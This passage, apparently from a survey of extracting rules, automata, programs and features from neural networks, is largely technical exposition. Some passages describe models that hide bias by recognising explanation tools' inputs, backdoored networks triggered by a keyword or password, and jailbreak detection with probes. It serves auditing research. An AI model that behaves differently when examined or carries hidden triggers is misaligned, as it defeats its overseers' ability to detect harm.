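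In most networks, an input can push the output up through one hidden unit and down through another. But these networks contain regular parts, such as a single hidden unit with its incoming links. The method extracts rules from each part and combines them in a way that preserves soundness, though the proof of completeness no longer applies. A hidden unit can be active to different degrees, but a rule treats it as either on or off. To stay sound, the method can accept only conclusions that hold for every degree of activation that counts as "on", so it loses some true rules. In tests on standard examples and real applications, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues still found that the extracted rules had very high fidelity.

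The ordering reduces the number of queries, but the boundary can still be enormous. For the lender's three conditions, the search needs six queries instead of eight. If a network approves applicants who meet at least five of ten conditions, the search must test all 252 combinations of exactly five and all 210 combinations of exactly four, or 462 of the 1,024 possible inputs. If the threshold is 25 of 50 conditions, the search skips more than three quarters of the possible inputs but must still test about 250 trillion. The method also simplifies the extracted rules, which makes them easier to read but does not make the boundary smaller.

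A better search method is unlikely to remove this problem altogether. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that checking whether a given rule holds is co-NP-complete for networks with ReLU or Heaviside transfer functions, both of which are common. ReLU turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, while the Heaviside function switches a unit fully on above a threshold. A single counterexample refutes a rule, and it can be confirmed by running the network once. But no known method can establish in reasonable time, for every network, that there are no counterexamples, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Mostefa Golea showed in 1996 that finding the shortest equivalent set of if-then rules is also intractable in the worst case. Particular networks can be much easier than the worst case, as Thrun's proofs about the robot arm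 show, but these results mean that nobody can promise a sound and complete extraction for any network a company might have trained.

### One layer at a time

Deep networks are also difficult for methods that extract rules unit by unit. To explain the output in terms of the inputs, these methods must replace each condition about a hidden unit with the rules for that unit, then repeat this for the layer below. If every rule has four conditions and each condition can be replaced by any of four rules, one substitution turns a single rule into 256 combinations, and the number grows rapidly with each further layer.

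Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, asked a more limited question: how well can a short rule describe a unit in terms of the layer just below it? They convert each unit's activation into a true-or-false condition by choosing the cut-off that says most about the network's answer. They then rank the units below by the size of their weights and try every M-of-N rule made from the top one, the top two, and so on. This reduces an exponential search to about *n*² rules for *n* inputs. It provably finds the best rule if all combinations of inputs can occur, but it may miss the best one if the inputs are correlated. Each rule R receives a score, and the lowest score wins:

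L(R) = E(R) + β × C(R)

E is the share of cases in which the rule and the unit disagree. C is the rule's complexity, based on its length when written without the M-of-N shorthand. A larger β favours shorter rules.

The method produced three rules for a unit in the first layer of a network that recognises pictures of clothing. The most accurate was a 5-of-13 rule, equivalent to 1,287 ordinary rules with five conditions each. A small penalty for complexity changed it to a 3-of-4 rule, equivalent to four ordinary rules, with less than twice the error. A heavy penalty left a single condition, with about five times the error. For this unit, the 3-of-4 rule looks like a good compromise between accuracy and simplicity.

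In the internal layers, Odense and d'Avila Garcez frequently found no rule that was both short and accurate, and they concluded that rule extraction "as a general purpose method" for explaining a network's internal logic may be impossible. The final layer, which converts activations into a probability for each category, was an exception. Rules that mentioned as few as 3 of its 128 input units were often more than 99 percent accurate.

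That figure is still a large improvement, but slightly less impressive than it sounds, because with ten equally common categories, a rule that always predicts "not this category" is right 90 percent of the time. The bigger limitation is that the three units are hidden units, so the rule identifies which units determine the answer without explaining what each one detects.

Several researchers have tried to fill this gap for convolutional networks, which look for patterns by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. In 2020, Joe Townsend and colleagues extracted rules over filters with a method called ERIC. NeSyFOLD, by Parth Padalkar, Huaduo Wang and Gopal Gupta, treats each filter in the last convolutional layer as on or off and learns a short logic program that predicts the network's answer from these on/off values. It then names the filters using images in which people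 have outlined and labelled the objects. A rule might be "bedroom if the *bed* filter is on and the *bathtub* filter is off".

Rules like this are far easier to read than rules about pixels, but they explain the network accurately only if the filters are named accurately. A filter labelled "bed" may also respond to sofas or striped curtains, so a rule that uses it can predict the network's answers correctly and still mislead the reader about the reason. Reducing each filter to on or off also discards how strongly it responded, which can lower fidelity.

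### Toolkits and recent experiments

Rule extraction for tabular data is now available as ready-made software. *The PSyKE Technology for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Calegari and Sabbatini, 2023) presents a library that lets users apply several extraction algorithms to the same model and compare the results. The library needs only a trained model and its data, and it can write the rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, or in a format that other software agents can read.

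A neural network trained on the Iris data, which give four measurements for flowers of three species, reached 99 percent accuracy. GridEx, an algorithm that divides the space of possible inputs into boxes and assigns one answer to each, described the network with three rules and 96 percent fidelity. CART, a standard tree learner, also needed three rules and reached 93 percent fidelity. Another algorithm, Iter, used five rules and reached only 79 percent.

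In a second experiment, the form of the rules affected both their number and their accuracy. The models predicted a power plant's output from four measurements and were simpler than neural networks. One was a linear regressor, a single equation with a coefficient for each input. Iter gives every box a constant value, so it needed 43 rules to approximate that equation, and its predictions were still off by 2.74 on average, for outputs that range from about 430 to 490. GridREx puts a linear formula in each box. For a different model on the same data, it needed five rules and was off by 2.52 on average, while Iter needed 22 rules and was off by 3.78. A long rule set can therefore mean that the model is complicated, or just that the extraction method uses a kind of rule that doesn't suit the model.

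Tree-based methods have done better in comparisons since then. *CORTEX* (2025) tested six rule extractors on networks with one and two hidden layers, and the tree-based ones were among the best for correctness and fidelity on every data set. The study's new method, also tree-based, was less robust than the other tree-based extractors. An older method, REFNE, failed to produce a complete set of rules.

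Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks*, return to examining the network's internal activity. Their prototype follows each input through the layers, records which units become active, and merges the resulting paths into a decision tree. This keeps the tree close to the network's computation, but the tree could become very large, because 20 on-off units can form over a million patterns.

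*xDNN(ASP)* (2026) extracts answer set programs, a type of logic program whose rules can have exceptions. It reports results only for the five tested network designs with accuracy above 90 percent. These networks reached 95.1 to 96.3 percent, the programs extracted from them 92.6 to 94 percent, and a decision tree learned directly from the data 84.4 percent. The study takes the programs' accuracy as a sign of high fidelity, but the network with 96.3 percent accuracy and its program with 94 percent could agree on anywhere from 90.3 to 97.7 percent of cases.

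Some researchers prefer to train networks that need no approximation. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) claims that extracting rules after ordinary training leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap", and proposes networks whose units can be read exactly as logical formulas if they meet a certain condition. If some units do not meet it, the formula is an approximation with a measurable error. The claim about ordinary training is often true in practice for networks of a useful size, but it is too strong in general, since small networks such as Craven's have exact rules and regular networks have a sound and complete extraction method.

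### Where rules and trees succeed and fail

Rule extraction works best when a network has a few dozen inputs with names that people understand, such as age or blood pressure, and when the chosen kind of rule suits the network's behaviour. It can also produce short rules for the final layers of deep networks, provided that another method explains the units in those rules. It works poorly on raw pixels. A rule such as "pixel 312 is bright and pixel 340 is dark" is easy to read, but if the object moves slightly to the left, those pixels show a different part of it.

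Within these limits, the methods meet the fidelity requirement more often than any other, typically at around 85 to 99 percent on the small data sets above. The test data provide a rough scope for the rules, but many studies do not report how the rules perform on other populations. There is a trade-off between comprehensibility and fidelity, since the limit of 15 questions keeps Trepan's trees readable but restricts how closely they can match a complicated network. Extracting rules that are both sound and complete is feasible for small or regular networks, but the hardness results suggest that it will remain infeasible for many others.

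Trepan does not attempt causal faithfulness, because it never examines the steps inside the network. MofN comes closer because it uses a small ablation test to decide which groups of links to remove, setting each group's contribution to zero and checking whether the unit's activation changes. However, it then averages and deletes weights, so its rules describe a simplified network rather than the original. Layerwise rules also fall short, because they predict one layer from the next without using interventions to show that the network depends on the units they name.

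MofN offers the clearest way to correct a network, because KBANN can already turn edited rules into one. Someone who edits a Trepan tree has to use the tree in place of the network or find another way to retrain the network.

None of these methods relies on a network's explanations of its own behaviour, but those that use invented inputs assume that the network treats them like real ones. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that exploit this assumption in LIME and a similar tool, SHAP. The classifiers discriminated by race on real cases but detected the tools' artificial inputs and gave harmless answers to them, so the explanations hid the bias. A network could detect Trepan's unrealistic applicants in the same way. An auditor who suspects a lender of cheating would do better to query the network with real applications or insist on seeing the weights.

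## Programs, automata and control policies

Rules and trees suit classifiers because every case has the same fixed set of inputs. A network that processes text or event logs, or steers a vehicle, handles a sequence instead. Its output at each step depends on what came before, and the sequence can have any length, so a description of the network needs a way to carry information from one step to the next.

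Suppose a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs whether the number of 1s is even. A table of its outputs for every string of 1 to 20 symbols has 2,097,150 rows and doesn't cover longer strings. An automaton can handle strings of any length with only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", by changing state whenever it reads a 1. A program can do the same with one variable and a loop.

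An automaton extracted from a network may count correctly on strings of any length even if the network itself does not. The network might count correctly for 100 symbols but fail by 1,000, in which case the automaton describes it accurately only on short strings. A short general description makes predictions about inputs that nobody has tried, so those predictions need to be tested against the network.

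### Automata from questions and counterexamples

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol it computes a new list of numbers, its state vector, from the previous vector and the symbol:

h_t = g(h_(t−1), x_t)

Another function turns the vector into an answer such as "accept" or "reject". Extracting an automaton requires finding which vectors the network treats alike and merging each such group into a single state.

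Early methods fixed the grouping in advance. In 1996, Christian Omlin and Lee Giles divided the range of each hidden value into equal intervals. With two intervals each, 8 hidden values give 256 boxes, but 100 give about 10^30. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) develops the grouping during extraction instead. It uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin introduced in 1987, which learns an automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question. Here the teacher is the trained network. A membership query asks whether the network accepts a particular string. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string and, if it doesn't, requests a counterexample.

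For example, suppose a network monitors a door lock and rejects any log that contains two failed attempts in a row. With "s" for a success and "f" for a failure, the extraction might go like this:

1. L* asks about the empty log, "s" and "f". The network accepts all three, so L* proposes an automaton with a single state that accepts everything.
2. A counterexample turns up: the network rejects "ff".
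3. The proposed automaton treats the empty log and "f" as the same state. But if one more failure follows, the network accepts the first and rejects the second, so L* separates them.
4. More membership queries lead to three states: the last attempt did not fail, the last attempt failed, and two failures in a row have occurred. This automaton is correct for logs of any length.

A membership query only requires running the network on one string, but an equivalence query is hard because no one can run the network on every string. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second, rougher automaton directly from the network's state vectors, starting with all vectors in one group, and trace the two automata in parallel. If two strings reach the same group of vectors but different states of the L* automaton, one of the automata must be wrong. The method then adds an ending to both strings that leads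 the L* automaton to accept one and reject the other, and runs the extended strings through the network. If the network's answers differ from the L* automaton's, the method has found a counterexample. Otherwise the grouping was too coarse, and a small classifier splits the group in two. In the door example, the empty log and "f" start in the same group but belong to different states of the final automaton. Adding "f" to each gives "f", which the network accepts, and "ff", which it rejects. This matches the automaton, so the group has to be split.

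Every counterexample found this way is genuine, and each state of the final automaton is based on an actual input. Each split adds only one group, so the method can handle long state vectors. But Weiss and colleagues point out that even when the two automata agree, the network may still differ from the proposed automaton. With only one group of vectors, the search in the door example would stop after logs of a single attempt and approve the automaton that accepts everything. The process can also run for a long time and produce more than 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues set limits and return the last automaton proposed.

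Extraction exposed faults that ordinary testing had missed in some networks trained on simple languages. These networks had scored 100 percent on both their training and test data but had not learned the intended language, and the extraction readily produced strings that they misclassified. Someone still had to know the intended language to recognise these errors.

### From hidden states to Python

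An automaton lists a network's states without explaining what they stand for. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, try to recover their meaning with a method called MIPS, which turns a recurrent network into a Python program. Tegmark is one of the researchers, and they present it as a modest first step towards the automated extraction that he and Omohundro had called for. It has four stages:

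1. *Train a small network.* MIPS looks for the smallest recurrent network that solves the task with 100 percent accuracy on test data.
2. *Simplify it.* Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so MIPS rewrites the network in a standard form that gives the same answers. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. *Turn hidden states into bits or integers.* When a network adds two binary numbers, 10,000 of its state vectors form four tight clusters, which represent two bits, the output digit and the carry. In other tasks the vectors lie on a regular grid. If a hidden value is only ever 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, and MIPS can replace the values with 1, 2, 4 and 5.
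4. *Fit a formula.* The network's updates are now a table of bits or integers. MIPS searches for the simplest formula that reproduces the table and inserts it into a Python loop.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks involving lists of numbers. It solved 32, counting a task as solved only if the program was always right. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that was given examples of the inputs and outputs, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, which leaves 19 that neither solved. The comparison is dated because current models write much better code, but MIPS does not depend on code written by people.

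The 30 failures are more informative because Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so in each case a working network existed and the extraction failed. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) list three of these tasks, "div_3", "magnetic" and "balanced_parenthesis". They add that MIPS cannot handle continuous quantities because it needs discrete hidden states. The third stage also scales badly when the states represent bits, because MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to bit patterns. There are 24 ways for four clusters, 40,320 for eight and about 21 trillion for sixteen.

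### Control policies as decision trees

A control policy chooses an action for the current situation, such as pushing a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The policy may need no memory of its own, because its action changes the situation and the new situation becomes its next input. This loop makes policies difficult to imitate. If a decision tree learns to imitate a neural network only from situations the network reached, one small error can take the tree into a situation that its training did not cover.

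Bastani and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), which introduced an algorithm called VIPER. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends it to several agents, describes the procedure clearly. The current tree controls the system for several runs, and VIPER labels each situation it reaches with the action that the network would have taken. VIPER adds these examples to the earlier ones, draws a new sample in which important situations are more common, and trains the next tree on it. After a set number of rounds it returns the best tree. The weight of a situation *s* in the sample is

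weight(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the reward to expect if the network stays in control, and Q(s, a) is the reward to expect if action *a* comes first. If the network expects a reward of 10 and the worst action would lower it to 9.5, the weight is 0.5. If the worst action would lower it to 0, the weight is 10, so that situation appears 20 times as often. The tree can then afford mistakes where they hardly matter.

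Bastani and colleagues used existing verification tools to prove that a tree for balancing the pole was stable, that a tree for a toy version of the video game Pong never lost, and that a tree for a variant of Atari Pong was robust to small changes in its input. The trees performed as well as the networks they were extracted from. However, the proofs apply only to the trees, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the tree instead of the network. The proofs for the pole and the toy game also depend on equations for how the pole or the ball moves.

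The inputs in these tests were already meaningful quantities, such as positions and speeds. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that VIPER works only with discrete actions, that its trees often have many nodes, and that nobody can work through a deep tree by hand. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are much smaller than those of an earlier imitation method, but that other trees balance size and performance better.

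### Transformers built to be read

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token (a word or part of a word) and processes all tokens in parallel. Components called attention heads move information between these vectors. For each token, a head weights the tokens it has access to, with weights that add up to 1, and copies the weighted average of their information into that token's vector. Other components then transform each vector separately.

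In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed a small programming language, RASP, around these operations. The "select" instruction specifies which positions each position takes information from, "aggregate" combines that information, and other instructions act on each position separately. Each instruction applies to every position at once, whatever the length of the sequence, so RASP programs need no explicit loop over it. The tool Tracr compiles RASP programs into the weights of a transformer, which gives researchers networks whose workings they already know. Tan, Maynard and colleagues write in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) that they know of no established way to get the same certainty about real-world transformers.

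One way to get a readable program is to restrict the transformer before training, as Friedman, Wettig and Chen did in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), each variable in their model has its own section of the vector, so variables never overlap the way they do in a distributed representation. Training adjusts the probabilities of discrete options instead of weights that can take any value, and the finished model translates directly into a program. Friedman and colleagues say they are designing a more interpretable transformer, not extracting rules from an existing one.

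Zhang and colleagues restrict their Discrete Transformer in a similar way but also allow continuous numbers. Each attention head ends up copying a single number from a single position, and each arithmetic unit usually takes only two numbers. After training, their method checks whether a head always looks a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value, and fits a formula to each arithmetic unit. For a network that reports whether two successive bits differ, the extracted code simplifies to

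y_t = x_t + x_(t−1) − 2 x_t x_(t−1)

This is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1, and 0 otherwise.

The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers, compared with 21 for MIPS. Both methods failed on the three tasks named earlier, though the Discrete Transformer's program for balanced parentheses was right 98 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for "magnetic". The Discrete Transformer also produced accurate formulas for five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object.

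A network's design can influence what researchers find in it. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a model normally used arithmetic to find the larger of two successive numbers. When they removed its arithmetic units, it learned an attention head that copied the larger number. A program extracted from a restricted model may therefore be little help in understanding how an ordinary transformer does the same task. With these restrictions, tasks that combine information from many positions may also need more layers as the sequence gets longer.

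### Recovering programs from ordinary transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, work with small transformers trained in the standard way. They first translate the whole network into a dialect of RASP. The translation is exact if the step that rescales the network's vectors can be replaced by a linear one. But the resulting program contains a variable for every route that information can take through the layers, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. They then remove parts of the program that have little effect on the output. Where possible, they also replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple named operations, such as "find a matching token".

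For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the exact translation had 16,201,616 lines and the final program had three. The shorter program counts how often each character has occurred and outputs the most frequent. The program for a model that sorts numbers repeatedly finds the smallest number larger than the current one.

Huang and colleagues trained their models on sequences of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 150. Extraction succeeded if the program gave the same answer as the model throughout at least 90 percent of the test sequences.

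| | Tasks | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, model copes with longer inputs | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic tasks, model does not | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, model copes with longer inputs | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, model does not | 3 | 0 |

This pattern supports the idea that a model copes with longer inputs because it has learned a simple general procedure. It also suggests that a failed extraction could serve as a warning that a model relies on tricks that work only at familiar lengths. The warning would be unreliable, since five of the language models coped with longer inputs and still yielded no program. Huang and colleagues regard failures on models that do not generalise as a finding about the models rather than a defect of the method. Their interpretation is plausible, but a failed search cannot prove that no short program exists.

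The recovered programs are more general than the circuits that mechanistic interpretability researchers usually look for, which tend to be tied to inputs of one length or form. An instruction such as "find the previous occurrence of this token" applies to inputs of every length and form. However, the 90 percent fidelity threshold is fairly generous.

### Python in place of attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, apply a similar idea to real language models, one attention head at a time. They show a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, examples of the weights that a head gives to different tokens, and ask it for a Python function that predicts those weights from the text. They generated programs for all 1,664 heads in four models (BERT-base, GPT-2-small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B) for about $150. To measure the match, they compare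 the real and predicted weights for every pair of tokens, then divide the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the match is 0.8/1.2, or 67 percent.

The reported average match between each head and its best program is 69 percent for GPT-2, 74 percent for TinyLlama and 79 percent for Llama-3B, although the appendix gives 61 and 67 percent for the first two. BERT, whose heads attend to both earlier and later tokens, was harder to match. For more than 95 percent of the heads in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the best program was written for a different head. The programs therefore describe common patterns more than they explain individual heads.

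They then replaced the heads' weights with the programs, starting with the best matches. With a quarter of the heads replaced in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, perplexity rose by as little as 16 percent on average. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a rise of 16 percent is like choosing among 11.6 equally likely tokens instead of 10. On six question-answering tests, the models lost no significant accuracy with 30 to 40 percent of their heads replaced. Each test had only 200 questions, so a drop of a few percentage points could have gone undetected.

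The result looks weaker against the natural baseline of deleting the heads. On the question-answering tests, deleting the same heads did about as little harm as replacing them until roughly half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's were gone. Many of the heads that are easiest to describe attend mainly to the first token and contribute little, so a program can replace them without capturing anything important. The programs had a clearer advantage once replacement reached heads that contributed more. Programs of the wrong type did far more harm than either deletion or programs of the right type, raising perplexity by over 1,000 percent by the time 5 to 10 percent of heads had been replaced.

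The programs also cover only part of what a head does. They predict where it attends, but the model's original weights still determine what it copies from there and what the later layers do with it. Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can almost completely capture the role of up to 30 to 40 percent of heads. That conclusion seems too strong given how well deletion worked.

### Language models that read weights

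In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT claimed that a language model could read a network's weights directly. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the printed weights of four small game-playing networks, and it named all four games. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises their other results. In one, Astra repaired a policy for driving a simulated car by changing 3.5 percent of its 171,664 weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

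Within days, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated and extended some of these experiments in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They confirmed that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could name the games, and that both did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled. They also asked Astra to write a network for Breakout without any training, then had both models translate this network back into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

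This fidelity is remarkable, but Astra had designed the network as a program. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, and most of its units acted as on-off switches. Comparing extraction to decompiling fits this case unusually well because the network had a readable original. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) likewise describes the networks that language models write as programs in network form. By contrast, in a Breakout network produced by ordinary training, nearly all the weights are in use and most are small.

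The models did much worse on trained networks. Goworek and colleagues trained networks for three new games and found that Astra could usually locate objects on the board but not work out how the game worked. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but missed that the player hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action. The first layer's weights correspond directly to squares on the board, so a simple heatmap shows the same layout.

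Finding hidden behaviour, which an auditor would want to do, was harder still. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million parameters each, one of which had been poisoned to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword. Astra could not run code. It picked out the poisoned model in all 10 attempts when the poison had been present throughout training, but in only 7 of 10 when the poison came from extra training at the end. Guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about one time in six. Astra also identified the malicious one of two small add-ons in 23 of 32 attempts, which would happen by chance about 1 percent of the time. It never found the keyword or correctly described what the malicious model did.

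Similarly, Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found that a language model could detect patterns in a network's weights but misread what they meant. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers, including some trained on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles. Claude correctly found two groups among the outputs. But when Ahmed changed the order of the categories, Claude still named them in the usual order, and all nine of its interpretations of category pairs were wrong. It also mistook an almost perfect classifier of satellite images for one of animal photographs, and labelled the output for trees "frog".

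Both studies are preliminary. Goworek and colleagues spent three days on theirs and based most results on one to five runs, and Ahmed ran most of his tests once. Neither study shows what a model could do with better tools or special training. Ahmed mentions language models that were trained specifically to read weights and, using external code, simulated small transformers with up to 99 percent accuracy.

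### How far this is from a frontier model

The complete programs come from networks that do one small, well-defined task, whereas the work on larger models covers only some of their parts. In Huang and colleagues' construction, each layer multiplies the number of variables by roughly the number of heads plus one. An exact translation of a model with 28 layers of 24 heads, like Llama-3B, would need more than 10^39 variables. Pruning the program in stages avoids writing them all out, but no one has shown that this works at such a size, and frontier models are much larger.

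The main obstacle may be the kind of task rather than size. Huang and colleagues think a simple RASP program is unlikely to express a whole language model because the training data are so varied, though a model may contain small programs for particular tasks such as copying. Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, without training it. Its networks averaged 50 percent accuracy, compared with 97 percent for a trained network of the same design and 82 percent for comparing each image with the average picture of each digit. A good explicit procedure may still exist, but this result gives little support to the claim that code can replace networks without loss of performance on tasks that do not already resemble programs.

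These methods often achieve excellent fidelity on small tasks. None guarantees soundness and completeness for an ordinary trained network, since even Huang and colleagues give up their exact translation when they start pruning. Their pruning tests internal parts of the network by intervening on them, as do the replacements by Hayes and colleagues, so both offer some evidence of causal faithfulness. Automata and VIPER's trees do not, because L* and VIPER check only the network's behaviour.

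Comprehensibility varies, since the extracted descriptions range from three-line programs to automata with tens of thousands of states, and the studies rarely test whether people can use them. Scope is easier to state than for most rule sets because researchers can report the input lengths they tested, but people may trust a program beyond those lengths because it runs on inputs of any length. Correctability is good when the extracted description replaces the network or part of it. An engineer can edit a VIPER tree that controls a machine, or a Python function that has replaced an attention head, and the change takes effect at once. However, editing an automaton extracted from a recurrent network does not change the network itself.

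None of the methods relies on a network's explanations of itself, but they could still miss behavior hidden in the network. A recurrent network that misbehaves only after an eight-letter password would be hard to catch with queries, since there are about 209 billion strings of eight letters. Using a language model to interpret the network adds another risk, because its interpretation may be wrong or dishonest. Hayes and colleagues can largely ignore this risk, since they score every program against the real head. But an auditor who asks a language model which of two networks is malicious cannot check the answer unless someone can run the suspect network.

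## Concepts, features and circuits from large networks

Nobody can yet extract a program for a whole language model, so researchers who study large networks usually look for something smaller, such as one concept the network represents or the steps behind a single answer. They work mainly with activations. Concepts share units, so researchers look for activation patterns across many units and then test those patterns by changing them.

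| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Probe or concept activation vector | activations for examples with and without a chosen concept | a direction that separates the two groups |
| Sparse autoencoder | activations for a large amount of text, without labels | a dictionary of directions, called features |
| Circuit finding | a behaviour, and pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant detail | the parts of the network that produce the behaviour |
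| Attribution graph | one prompt, and a more readable replacement for parts of the model | a graph of the features that led to the next token |

### A direction for a concept

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. A researcher chooses a concept, runs examples with and without it through the network, and trains the probe to tell them apart. Most probes are linear, which means that they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results:

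score = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + … + w_n a_n + b

The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a set of activations lies along it. In the earlier example of four units that respond to a dog, a wolf and a sofa, no single unit identified the dog. But the first unit's activation minus the fourth's is 0.6 for the dog, 0 for the wolf and −0.1 for the sofa, so a probe with a threshold of 0.3 identifies the dog.

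Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018 to find out which concepts affect an image classifier's answers. They trained a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from its activations for random pictures. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the boundary between the two groups. For each picture of a zebra, they then calculated whether moving the activations slightly in this direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". If the score would rise for most zebra pictures, stripes probably matter to the classification.

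An ordinary probe lacks this second step. It can show that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that the network uses that information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe many studies from 2016 to 2019 that looked for properties such as sentence length in a layer's activations. They urge caution about what finding such information can prove.

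Probes can still be very good detectors. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one to recognise harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model. Some of the training prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to get round a model's refusals. The hardest test used different jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters. The probe's AUROC was 0.999, which means that it gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.9 percent of the time.

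A probe detects only the concept it was trained to detect, and training it requires labelled examples. Labels are a particular problem for probes meant to detect whether a statement is true.

### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. It converts an activation vector *a* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild the vector by adding up one direction *d* for each active feature:

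f = ReLU(W a + b)

â = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_m d_m + c

Training adjusts the weights and directions to lower the loss

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty on feature strengths, which keeps the list of active features short. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths small and the directions long. A larger λ gives shorter lists and larger errors. If including a faint feature would lower the reconstruction error by 0.3 but add 0.4 to the penalty, training will leave it out, and whatever the feature represented becomes part of the error.

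The features come without labels, so a person or a language model writes one for each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. These labels can easily be wrong. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, made many mistakes when labelling features for addition, although addition is simple enough to check a feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. For example, they thought a feature was for sums ending in 5 when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be much less reliable for something like refusals, where no such check exists.

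Features can also be narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but no feature was active for all twelve.

### When simple probes did better

Smith and colleagues also tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful requests. They expected a classifier built from a few features to perform better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than an ordinary probe, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. A classifier using a single feature could not fit even the training data. One using about 20 features could, and it did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

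To test whether the autoencoders were losing relevant information, they trained probes on the reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the further training. A drop of 0.048 from 0.999 means that a harmful prompt ranks below a harmless one about 5 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent.

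Reconstruction errors also affect what a model writes. In 2024, OpenAI's researchers passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features, and the model then performed only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. The features an auditor reads therefore describe a noticeably weaker model than the one being audited.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on many more data sets and found that simple alternatives could match most of what autoencoders achieved, including finding faults in data. Google DeepMind's team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

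Smith and colleagues point out that their comparison somewhat favours the probe, because an autoencoder had helped them clean the data first. One of its features responded to question marks, which led them to discover that only the harmless examples contained questions. Without this correction, the probe might have learned to detect questions. They add that autoencoders can reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* acknowledges that future autoencoders may be useful even if current ones disappoint. Harmful intent may also not reduce to a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have lost to the probe.

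The results are strong evidence against using features to detect a concept for which good labels exist. They matter less to an auditor who does not know what to look for. But such an auditor cannot conclude that the model lacks a concept just because no feature represents it, since the concept may be in the reconstruction error.

### Finding circuits by intervention

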